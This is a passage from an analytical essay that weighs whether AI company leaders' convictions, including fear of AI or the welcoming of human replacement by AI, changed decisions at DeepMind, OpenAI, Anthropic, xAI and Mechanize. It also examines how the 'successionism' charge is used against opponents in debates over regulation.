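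Money explains DeepMind's sale to Google well enough. *DeepMind and Google* gives the price as $600 million and reports that Peter Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000 per cent return. Money explains the ethics board less well, because an investor who wants the highest price has no reason to impose conditions on the buyer. Reputation might explain it better. Promising an ethics board reassures nervous researchers and journalists, and the buyer gives up very little if the board has no power.

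Later events suggest that the promised ethics board had very little power. Isaacson writes that Page agreed to create a "safety council" with Musk as a member. It met once, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Page, Hassabis and Google's chair, Eric Schmidt, were among those who attended, and Musk concluded that the council was a sham. The council may have been the ethics board or a separate body. For years DeepMind would not say who sat on the ethics board or confirm that it had ever met.

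DeepMind's leaders then sought a stronger guarantee, proposing a partial separation from Google or a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended those talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021). Google had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, so giving it away made no financial sense. Instead, an ethics board of mostly Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

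DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power just before they signed the deal with Google. Afterwards, they depended on Google to hold itself to its promise. Google would have found it much harder to ignore a veto for outside directors or a right to buy the company back. Those terms would also have been harder to negotiate, and Hassabis may have judged that access to Google's computers was worth the risk.

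### Anthropic's founders and the chatbot they held back

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020. Fourteen other researchers, including his sister Daniela, eventually joined him at Anthropic, according to Contrary Research. The founders say they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. They made it a public benefit corporation, a structure OpenAI's business later adopted.

This may be a story of conscience, but the tests give that reading little support. Amodei has also said that the group trusted one another and wanted to work together, which is a common reason to start any business. He had helped to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models, so he knew better than almost anybody how valuable the next ones might be. A founder also gets a large shareholding and has no boss. The public benefit form permits directors to make sacrifices but doesn't require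 them to.

In December 2020, nobody knew that AI companies would soon be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The founders took a real risk when they gave up secure positions at a leading lab for a start-up with no product, but people who care only about money often take the same risk. Without letters or emails from the months before they left, we cannot tell whether they resigned out of ambition or conviction.

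Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Amodei knew that releasing it could bring fame and fortune, but he was worried about the consequences and chose to keep testing it internally, Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and received the attention and investment.

Amodei discussed the decision again on a podcast in February 2026. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported that he said Anthropic had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build safely, and that he called the choice "very commercially expensive". He seems right about the expense, because ChatGPT became the name people use for this kind of product, and Anthropic might have had that advantage.

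At least part of the delay may have less flattering explanations. A company of 50 people may have been unable to run a service for millions. NDTV gives March 2023 as the launch date of Claude 1, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. Fear of starting a race can't explain those last months, because the race had already started, but further safety testing or an unfinished product might. The story has since become good publicity for a company that markets itself as more careful than its competitors, and both published versions seem to rely mainly on Amodei's own account, given after everyone knew what the company had lost by waiting.

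Still, a start-up that wants only to grow doesn't usually hold back its best product. Caution is the more likely reason for the first three months of the delay, unless records from 2022 emerge showing that a shortage of computers was to blame. It is unclear whether the delay achieved anything. Some people in the field suspect that OpenAI heard about Claude and that this encouraged it to hurry.

### The removal of Sam Altman

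OpenAI's founders had given a non-profit board power over the company so that it could put humanity ahead of profit. On 17 November 2023 the board used that power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that it had lost confidence in his leadership. By 21 November he had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

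The official reason for Altman's dismissal was that he had misled the board, a reason any board might have for dismissing a chief executive. It had nothing to do with human extinction or any other philosophy. More evidence about his honesty came out at the 2026 trial, where Musk's lead lawyer confronted him with what Sutskever, the former technology chief Mira Murati and others had said about it, and asked whether he was completely trustworthy. After a pause Altman said, "I think so," according to The Mendocino Voice.

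But in 2017 Sutskever had already linked Altman's character to the question of who should control AGI. In the same email in which he objected to Musk's demands, he wrote that he and Brockman hadn't been able to fully trust Altman's judgement and didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. He asked Altman whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". Six years later Sutskever was one of the directors who voted Altman out. The email is suggestive, but it doesn't prove what Sutskever was thinking in 2023. It also praised Altman for standing up to Musk, and Brockman, who had co-signed it, took Altman's side in the crisis.

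Commercial motives poorly explain why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. He was the company's public face, and removing him without warning put its funding and staff at risk. A board that answered to shareholders might have tolerated an evasive chief executive who was making its shareholders rich. OpenAI's directors had a duty to the mission instead, and could treat his lack of candour as a safety issue. They may also have disliked him or been protecting their own authority. Even so, the founders had acted on their convictions in 2015 to create the only kind of board likely to dismiss him.

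The directors who fired Altman couldn't keep him out. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, many of whom had a financial stake in the company, threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer. Musk's lawyers, who are not neutral, claimed in the 2024 complaint that Altman and Brockman had used Microsoft's leverage to force the directors out. In support, they quoted Microsoft's chief executive, who said during the crisis that it wouldn't matter if OpenAI disappeared the next day, because Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the data.

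The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not in practice keep him out, because doing so might have lost them nearly all the staff. They also made themselves easier to overrule by saying so little about their reasons. They gave staff who had joined to protect humanity no argument that humanity was at stake, so those staff could side with their friends and protect the value of their shares with a clear conscience.

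### Anthropic's refusal to the Defense Department

In the most recent case, the conviction has held so far. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. The two sides later fell out over how the department could use Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States.

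When the negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label restricts the use of Claude by the armed forces and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers.

The courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with the majority finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

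Losing the contract was probably the smaller part of the cost to Anthropic. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A firm that builds aircraft parts for the Pentagon may decide it's simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove which department used it for what. Anthropic could presumably have avoided this by agreeing to the Pentagon's wording.

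The evidence linking the decision to the belief is also unusually good, because it dates from the time of the decision and does not depend on an executive's memory ten years later. Anthropic asked for the two limits during the negotiations, before it had a lawsuit to win or sympathy to attract, and kept to them when it was penalized.

The refusal may also be good for business. Anthropic wants customers and recruits to think of it as the responsible company, and a public fight with the Pentagon advertises that better than a policy document would. It might also have feared being blamed if a weapon running Claude killed the wrong people. These motives probably contributed to the decision. But a company that cared only about its reputation could have accepted vaguer language and announced that it had secured important protections. That would have hurt the company less and satisfied most people.

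Anthropic had accepted the military contract but objected to two uses of the technology. Its refusal could not stop those uses, because the department can buy AI from other companies, but Anthropic could decide whether its own model was used for them.

### When convictions counted

The table gives a rough verdict on each decision. "Partly" means that the evidence points both ways.

| Decision | Stated beforehand | Costly | Business explains it less well | Evidence from the time |
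|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk tries to keep DeepMind from Google | Probably | Unknown | Unclear | Weak |
| Musk and Altman start OpenAI as a non-profit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Strong |
| DeepMind's founders ask for an ethics board | Yes | Unknown | Partly | Some |
| Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI | Probably | Partly | No | Weak |
| Anthropic holds back Claude in 2022 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Weak |
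| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Yes | Yes | Probably | Strong |

Leaders' convictions seem to affect a company most when they found it, write the rules for governing it or refuse to do something. Founders have no investors to overrule them yet, and can choose a non-profit structure in an exchange of emails. Five years later, the same choice would need the consent of people with billions of dollars at stake. Refusing is easier than most acts of conscience because one company can do it alone, whereas slowing the whole industry requires every company to take part.

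In these cases, governance rules did a poor job of preserving founders' convictions under pressure. Google executives ended up controlling DeepMind's ethics board. OpenAI's directors used their power once, to fire Sam Altman, and most of them lost their seats. The company later removed its cap on investors' returns. The rules had some effect, since the directors couldn't have fired Altman without them, but they failed when the people whose money or work the company needed wanted something else.

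Where a conviction was involved in these cases, it was mostly concern for humans. Musk and Altman feared extinction and a monopoly on AI, Hassabis feared that machines might dispose of us, and Anthropic objected to machines that kill without a person deciding. Only Page reportedly welcomed replacement, and the best-documented effect of his remark, if it had one, was to encourage his friend Musk to help set up a competitor. These cases don't prove that welcoming replacement never matters, because leaders have good reason to publicise their concern for humanity and to keep any contrary view out of their emails.

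Concern for humans did not reliably make humans safer either. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court papers, warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to give its research away might increase the danger to the world. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and started the race that Anthropic says it had held Claude back to avoid. In 2023 Musk told Isaacson that he was starting an AI company because he needed to focus on making AI safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all exist partly because someone thought AI was too dangerous to leave to the people who already had it.

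## Looking for decisions that welcoming replacement has changed

Fear of AI helped to create at least three AI companies, but no public document or testimony establishes that anyone at an AI company made a different decision because they welcomed human replacement or could accept it. Suspicions about Google under Larry Page, Elon Musk's AI company and a start-up called Mechanize are worth examining, but in each case a more ordinary motive explains what happened about as well.

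### Google under Page

Page ran Google when it bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk is the main person who connects Google's conduct with Page's philosophy. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports Musk's claims that he learned from conversations with Page how little Page worried about AI safety, and that he wanted OpenAI to be the opposite of Google. This testimony describes Page's attitude but doesn't identify anything Google would have done differently under someone else.

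Google's purchase of DeepMind is a poor candidate. Facebook wanted DeepMind too, and Mark Zuckerberg isn't known for wanting digital minds to replace humans, so that view isn't needed to explain why Google bought the company. DeepMind's choice of buyer also seems practical. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

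Decisions about restraint are a better place to look. Slashdot quotes a version of Page's argument in which he contended that restraining the rise of digital minds would be wrong. A chief executive who believed that would have a reason to refuse safeguards. DeepMind's founders wanted safeguards, and ten people familiar with Hassabis's career at Google told Reuters (2025) that his efforts to make the lab independent lasted several years.

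Alphabet's final refusal in 2021 made financial sense regardless of what anyone there believed. Page had stepped down as its chief executive in December 2019, although he and his co-founder Sergey Brin still held most of the votes. He had also agreed to a safety council, which is odd for someone who thinks restraint is wrong. His critics can answer that he agreed because the council restrained nothing. They may be right, but a chief executive who simply disliked committees would have ended up with the same council, so its weakness doesn't show that he welcomed replacement.

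If Page's belief that AI is the next stage of cosmic evolution had any effect, my best guess is that it made him willing to accept losses on AI for longer. But Google under Page also spent years funding self-driving cars and internet balloons, which no one sees as successors to humanity, so he may have been patient with AI for other reasons.

### Musk before and after

Musk looks like a natural experiment. He once funded a laboratory because he feared replacement, and in October 2026 he described the spread of superintelligence as success for a "bootloader". If his views changed along with his words, and the change affected his company, its safety practice should have got worse afterwards.

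The worst reports about xAI came before the post. OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026) records complaints from former employees that xAI had weakened its safeguards, reportedly with Musk's encouragement. Its chatbot, Grok, had generated over a million sexualised images, some involving minors. That was in February 2026, the same month that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced he was leaving (Nolan, 2026). Not everyone left over safety; in The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, one former engineer complains that all the AI labs are building the same thing and that it's boring.

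In TechCrunch's *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*, two former employees did talk about safety. One called it "a dead org". The other said Musk wanted Grok to be "more unhinged" because he more or less equates safety with censorship. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job, according to the headline of MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). If the second employee is right, Musk's belief about free speech weakened his company's safeguards, but someone can hold that belief without welcoming human replacement.

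By September the company was publicizing its safety measures. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported that the new model had extra safeguards and, by the company's own account, had set records on two tests of blocking malicious biology and hacking requests. A week earlier, Musk had proposed that AI companies let their rivals test each new model before release, so that companies weren't judging their own models. The Paper's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) adds that Musk, after posting that Amodei was right, clarified that he meant right about the danger and wasn't endorsing Amodei's whole plan for a slowdown.

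The safety record was at its worst months before the bootloader post and, at least on paper, was improving just before it, so the timing doesn't support the charge. Musk's change of mind could instead be dated to April 2025, when he wrote that humanity "increasingly appears" to be a bootloader. The weak safeguards would then come after the change, but so would the improvements. The two months since October are too short a time to judge a company that takes months to build a model. SpaceX testified about AI safety to New York's city council that month, after missing an earlier hearing and receiving a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026). Many companies dislike hearings, whatever their views on human replacement, so the missed hearing is little evidence for the charge.

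Too much else changed at the same time for a clean comparison. SpaceX took over xAI, prepared to list its shares and bought Cursor, which makes coding tools, for $60 billion. It was also dealing with a global scandal over Grok's images. Any of these might have made the company more or less careful. The bootloader post also had a commercial setting. On 4 October, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported that the AI division would become SpaceXSI because President Trump wanted people to say "Super Intelligence". The post followed within about a day. The copy in Torres shows that it was a reply to a fan who had pointed out that Musk was already saying "SI" in 2014.

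Axios reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, spent hours suggesting a simpler theory of Musk, that he worries more about safety whenever someone else is in charge. Savitt was paid to make Musk look bad, but the theory fits fairly well. Musk was frightened when Google led the field, and calmer about for-profit AI once he owned a company developing it. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that when Musk was asked under oath whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, he said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too.

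Two of Musk's remarks to staff in August 2026 sound more like successionism. Hong (2026), in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*, reports that he told SpaceX employees they would be Grok's "parents" because it was going to train on company data. Here Musk uses Sutton's comparison to support a data policy. Any AI company would like to train on what its engineers write, whatever its philosophy, though the family language may make the policy easier to accept.

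The other remark worries me more. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, cites a report from The Information that Musk told Cursor's staff AI will inevitably become impossible to control, so SpaceX must build it first. Landymore asks why it should matter who builds it first if nobody can control it. Musk might answer that the first builder can shape its goals before losing control of it. But if losing control is certain, money spent on keeping control starts to look wasted. Someone who dreads that outcome can reason this way as easily as someone who welcomes it, so fatalism could cause much of the damage that critics attribute to successionism.

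### Mechanize and the worth of AIs

Mechanize comes closest to combining a published philosophy with a business plan. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, launched it in April 2025. "Our goal is to fully automate work," Besiroglu said, and he wanted to do it "as fast as possible" (New York Times, quoted in Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, 2025). Automating everybody's job is different from getting rid of everybody, but it would create the conditions in which *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will lose their influence.

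Barnett has argued in public that the lives of AIs could have moral value. He isn't a successionist in the plain sense, since he calls human extinction a devastating tragedy and says he doesn't want AI to replace anyone by force, himself included. But he denies that extinction would destroy everything of value in the future, because AIs might carry on a civilisation worth having. He concludes that it could be right to speed AI up to save people through better medicine, even if this slightly raised the risk of extinction.

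An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that denial. Suppose that getting advanced AI a year sooner would save 10 million lives but add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the added risk amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and hurrying is slightly better than waiting. If we also count 800 billion future people whom extinction would prevent from living, the expected loss rises to 808 million lives, and hurrying is far worse than waiting. Someone who thinks AI lives would make up for the missing human ones can leave out the added 800 million, which makes hurrying the better choice again. Their belief about successors reverses the decision even though they don't want humans to die.

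A critic told Barnett that he seemed to be sliding towards the view that extinction might be fine, arguing that only that view makes the moral worth of AIs a reason to press on regardless of the danger. The example suggests that the critic is wrong, because someone can think extinction is bad without thinking it worse than anything else could ever be. But the example also weakens the case that Barnett's view of AIs drives his conclusion, because someone who cares nothing for AIs reaches the same conclusion by ignoring people who don't exist yet. Barnett also complains that supporters of a pause would sacrifice living people for future ones who will probably never be born.

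A founder who thought of AI as just a tool could have written the same business plan without sharing the beliefs of Mechanize's founders. Fortune reported at the launch that venture capitalists and companies looking to save money had welcomed start-ups of this kind, and it named others, including Mercor and Artisan. Mechanize said it would begin with white-collar work, which requires no robots. Its competitors aimed at particular departments or tasks, while Mechanize aimed at all human labour. That wider ambition might reflect the founders' beliefs, but it might also reflect how start-ups get attention.

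Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor" when Mechanize launched. She complained that he had stopped trying to keep the world safe from powerful AI, which could be true whatever he or Barnett thinks AIs are worth. Telling whether belief or business drives the company's decisions would require a case where the two conflicted, such as Mechanize turning down a profitable contract because the customer wanted humans to stay in charge. No such case is public. These statements all date from the company's early days, and its founders may have changed their plans or their minds since 2025.

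### Why the evidence might be missing

Welcoming replacement could change decisions and leave very little trace. If a chief executive never asks for a safety review, the omission won't appear in any minutes. Someone who pushes for a risky release can cite a rival's launch date, and may not know which reason moved them. And people who know their view is taboo, like the guests at Faggella's symposium, are unlikely to put it in a board paper.

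Speaking up can also put an employee's job at risk. In Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), the engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. His complaint says he feared that Grok would incite discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). If he's telling the truth, his dismissal gave his colleagues a reason not to raise safety concerns themselves.

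On the other hand, these companies' internal affairs often become public. The Musk trial put OpenAI's founding emails on the internet, former xAI staff talked to reporters, and Kim sued. The disclosures were embarrassing, but they were about money, control, dishonesty and neglect. If a wish for human replacement regularly influenced decisions, evidence of it would probably have come out too.

The more likely proof was to surface, the more its absence should lower suspicion. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 imaginary worlds like ours, a belief that human replacement is welcome has changed an important decision at a frontier company. Suppose also that proof surfaces in 30 per cent of those worlds, or 60, and stays hidden in the other 140. In the remaining 800 worlds, the belief has never changed such a decision, but in 1 per cent of them, or eight, a forged memo or a misread joke looks like proof.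 In the other 792, nothing that looks like proof appears.

We have seen no apparent proof so far, so we are in one of the 932 quiet worlds. Of these, 140 contain a changed decision, so the probability of a changed decision falls from 20 per cent to about 15. If a convincing memo turned up, we would be in one of the 68 worlds with apparent proof. The proof is genuine in 60 of them, so the probability would rise to 88 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for quiet worlds with other starting probabilities.

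| Chance that proof would have surfaced by now | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 49% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% |

The lack of reports that Musk's October post has affected his company belongs in the top row, because there has been almost no time for anything to happen, let alone leak. Page gave up the chief executive's job seven years ago, so a lack of reports about him should count for more, but no trial has exposed Google's early discussions of AI the way one exposed OpenAI's emails. I would put him nearer the middle row than the bottom one.

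### What a finding would look like

Any of these would change the picture:

- a memo or message from the time in which someone with authority rejects a safeguard because AI ought to take over from humans;
- testimony to the same effect from people who were in the room, preferably people who aren't suing anybody;
- a leader's refusal, on these grounds, of a safeguard so cheap that competition can't explain the refusal;
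- a company that adopts the safeguard as soon as that leader goes, with the same rivals and the same investors.

The memo would be the most convincing evidence on its own. The last item would need other evidence to support it, since a new leader often arrives with a new strategy, and the board may have wanted both.

A decision made out of concern for AIs could easily be mistaken for one that welcoming replacement has changed. Dean Ball, in a post that Torres reproduces, says Musk has recently suggested that AI models have "moral patienthood", meaning that it's possible to wrong them. If Musk's company kept an old model running for that reason, a belief about the worth of AIs would have changed a decision, but with little consequence beyond the electricity used. If the company refused for the same reason to build a way to shut down a dangerous model, that would be much closer to what the critics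 fear.

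## Judging when the charge is used to discredit opponents

Nobody has shown that a wish for human replacement changed a decision at an AI company, so accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and with few restrictions, can reasonably ask why the charge keeps coming up in arguments about regulation. They complain that critics attribute the most extreme thing anyone on their side has written to everybody who opposes new rules. In the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a defender of effective accelerationism (e/acc) objects to "smears" that anyone who accepts the movement's premises must be happy for an AI to murder everybody.

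Some conservatives make a similar complaint about their own side. After Senator Josh Hawley attacked transhumanism in September 2025, *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia* in The American Conservative replied that he needed "a terrifying enemy" to sell his version of populism.

### What e/acc's founders wrote

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who leads e/acc, posts as "Beff Jezos". In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and another pseudonymous founder tried to derive the movement's principles from physics (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). They start from a theory that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up. Life does this well, they argue, and intelligence helps it do so better. They regard a market economy as a further kind of intelligence, because competing firms find whatever is useful and put it to work. They conclude that the universe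 favours larger, more intelligent civilisations, and that people should follow its "will" by speeding things up.

Even if the physics is right, it doesn't determine what anyone should do. A commenter on the post imagined a doctor declining to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

Critics usually quote the founders' line about having no particular allegiance to biology, but other lines in the same list go further. The founders write that parts of the movement, including Verdon, consider themselves "post-humanists", that consciousness will have to move into non-biological materials to reach the stars, and that staying attached to the human form forever is counterproductive. However, they don't write that humans should die out, and a civilisation could send conscious machines to other stars while leaving people on Earth undisturbed.

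Verdon was blunter in December 2022. The e/acc manifesto had made preserving "the light of consciousness" humanity's overarching goal, and someone on X asked him to confirm that the consciousness didn't have to be human. Torres quotes his reply in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*: "Yes. Correct." Verdon added that he was working on moving consciousness into inorganic matter.

Torres also quotes denials from the movement. Garry Tan, the start-up investor, wrote that e/acc doesn't mean replacing humans with robots, and that more technology would bring more humans and more AIs. In one issue of the e/acc newsletter, its writers answered "No" to the question of whether they wanted to get rid of humans, but in another they wrote that the movement "isn't human-centric". Torres suspects that the friendlier statements are marketing.

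They may be, but Tan and Verdon are different people, and a movement with no membership list can include both. Participants in another LessWrong discussion, *What is up with e/acc*, also disagreed. One thought that most supporters like new technology and expect it to improve people's lives. Another replied that many of them talk openly about AI as humanity's successor.

The defender who complained of smears also points out that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That reasoning counts against a future of unconscious machines, but a world with no humans and a trillion conscious machines could contain far more consciousness than ours does. The founders also dismiss the worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligence because they think evolution would put it at a disadvantage. Much depends on this claim, but they give no evidence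 for it.

### Andreessen's fifty billion people

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is much harder to portray as a successionist. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that "All the machines work for us". He thinks the human population could easily grow to 50 billion, and then further as people settle other planets, and he names "depopulation" as an enemy. He opposes a universal basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals", so he would presumably also object to being looked after by a superintelligence. The section "Becoming Technological Supermen" gives a hostile reader more to quote, because in it he wants technology to be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown" and writes of conquerors. But the conquerors are people, and he ends the section by declaring a belief in humanity.

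The evidence on the other side is mostly the list of "patron saints" at the end. It has 56 entries, including Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Nick Land, the philosopher whose writing inspired accelerationism. It also includes Adam Smith, Andy Warhol and John Galt, a character in a novel. Andreessen clearly wanted his readers to look up e/acc's founders, which is some evidence of sympathy. But nobody could agree with all 56. An author's plain statements should count for more than a list of names when the two conflict.

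Andreessen asserts that people will always be the masters of technology, but he never explains how they would control systems much cleverer than themselves, or what would happen if those systems stopped working for us. He calls letting people die when AI could have saved them a form of murder, but doesn't weigh those deaths against the people AI might kill. A critic could fairly call this reckless, but that is a different charge from welcoming human replacement.

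He also treats his opponents much as accelerationists complain of being treated. He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology and life, and believes that people taken in by it suffer from resentment. This doesn't answer an engineer who has found a fault in a particular model.

### Gebru, Torres and a seven-part label

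Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the label TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They think the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks rather than AGI.

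The recommendation may well be right, because hospitals can test a program that reads X-rays against thousands of known cases, whereas nobody can list everything a general system might do. But that argument doesn't depend on what AGI researchers think of eugenics. A field can also abandon the beliefs it grew out of, as chemistry did with alchemy. The history gives people a reason to look for prejudice in today's AI systems and companies, but it doesn't show that the prejudice is there.

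Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* asks whether the label is informative. Brennan defines a transhumanist as someone who favours technologies that would give people things like indefinitely long lives, extra senses or a genius for mathematics. Many people might like one or two of those without having any opinion on what should succeed humanity. The label also covers people who want opposite policies. Torres applies it to Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so the label doesn't show whether someone wants AI development to speed up or stop.

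The original claim was about the ideologies driving the race, and Globaia notes that not everyone associated with them believes all of it. Popular versions tend to leave out that qualification. The introduction to Jacobin's (2025) interview with Torres named Peter Thiel and Elon Musk as tech titans who see the replacement of humans by digital posthumans as progress. Four months earlier, in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) had quoted Thiel as preferring to keep his body rather than become a computer program, and had written that, as far as Torres could tell, Thiel didn't endorse replacing people with separate AIs. The magazine's editors may have written the introduction, but it would have given readers the wrong idea about Thiel.

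Torres sometimes treats a consequence of people's plans as if it were their goal. The same article argues that uploading your mind would only make a copy of it, and quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a very sophisticated form of suicide. If Pigliucci is right, people who upload themselves will kill themselves by mistake while trying to stay alive. Similarly, Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* treats Altman's hope of merging with AI as a path to human extinction.

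But Torres points out that many transhumanists and longtermists use "humanity" to include any posthuman descendants we may have. Someone who uses the word this way could truthfully promise to prevent human extinction and regard the promise as kept after the last biological human had died. Torres objects to the word "successionism" because of the same worry.

### Hawley and the populist right

The charge is popular on the American right too. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, attacks transhumanism so often on his *War Room* broadcasts that the programme appointed an editor for the subject, Joe Allen. Hawley's speech to the National Conservatism Conference on 4 September 2025 is easier to assess because the prepared text is public.

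Hawley argued that transhumanists want to overcome common limits and weaknesses, and that this means "replacing common people". The quotation is accurate. Adams (2025), in *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People*, reported the line from the speech as delivered. (Adams also has Hawley listing "common laws" where the prepared text has "common loves", so even a friendly report is worth checking.)

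The inference is poor, though, because a doctor who cures a common disease doesn't replace the patients. Hawley also uses "replace" to mean both a machine taking a trucker's job, which unemployment pay might help with, and a machine taking the trucker's place on Earth.

Hawley quotes no living developer who wants ordinary people gone, and his evidence about what transhumanists want comes mainly from a 1957 essay by Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley takes this to mean that only an elite would reach the new state. But in the same essay Huxley wrote of the whole species transcending itself, rather than an individual here and there.

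Later in the speech he nearly abandons the question of motives, saying that AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". If so, his argument doesn't need them to be transhumanists, and he is describing something closer to gradual disempowerment. His proposals don't depend on anyone's philosophy either. He wants to allow only humans to drive cars and trucks, make companies report when they replace a worker with a machine, and have the government inspect frontier AI systems. People can judge whether inspections would work without knowing what chief executives believe. Hawley (2026) returned to the subject the following June in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, and his office summarised his concerns as jobs, data centres and safety.

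Hawley's critics were not much more careful about motives. Faster, Please!, a pro-technology newsletter, reported him as claiming that the AI revolution is mostly a "transhumanist plot". That is partly right. He did say that transhumanism drives much of the AI race, but the newsletter left out his remark that the boosters' beliefs don't matter. The writer in The American Conservative gives no evidence that Hawley is insincere, and has an agenda too. He wants robots to pick fruit so that America needs fewer migrants, and he wants conservatives to get back to fighting the left. But he also objects to the policy itself, arguing that China would carry on without such rules and overtake the United States. Hawley would need to answer that argument whatever the writer's motives.

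Accusations also spread between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. The New American's *The Tech Giants Whose GOAL Is Human Extinction* supports its headline with quotations from the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, taken from the left-leaning magazine Salon. Ord wrote that reaching our full potential would probably involve "us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Bostrom warned against permanently ruling out such a change. Neither philosopher runs a tech giant, and hoping that humanity will be transformed does not imply hoping that it will die out.

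### What a motive can't prove

A charge can be true even if the accuser has a motive for making it. Hawley might need an enemy and Torres might dislike billionaires, but a particular developer could still want humans replaced. Such a motive is a good reason to look up the full quotation.

People also make the opposite mistake of treating one real quotation as proof against a whole movement. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that if we could create artificial beings with better lives than ours, we should "engineer our extinction" to free up the planet's resources for them. Torres quotes this accurately, and it is about as extreme as the published arguments get. But it is evidence only about Shiller, and to extend it to other transhumanists, a critic would have to show that they agreed with him, for example by repeating the argument as their own or paying to put it into practice.

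Five signs suggest that someone is using the charge mainly to discredit an opponent:

1. The accuser assigns a group's view to an individual.
2. The accuser reports a forecast as a wish.
3. The accuser doesn't hold allies to the same standard.
4. The accuser can't name a decision that the belief affected.
5. The accuser answers an argument about a rule with the opponent's biography.

People who are sincerely afraid make all of these mistakes too, so one sign is only weak evidence that the charge is meant to discredit an opponent. Several together suggest that the accuser has given us reasons to dislike the developer but no reason to fear them.

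Musk is an example of the third. He once posted that the real battle was between "extinctionists" and "humanists", and he counts himself among the humanists. But his company Neuralink aims to connect human brains with AI, which many people who share his dislike of extinctionists would find alarming if anyone else were doing it. Torres calls that extinctionism too. This goes too far, since a person with an implant is still alive, but Torres is at least applying the same standard to both sides.

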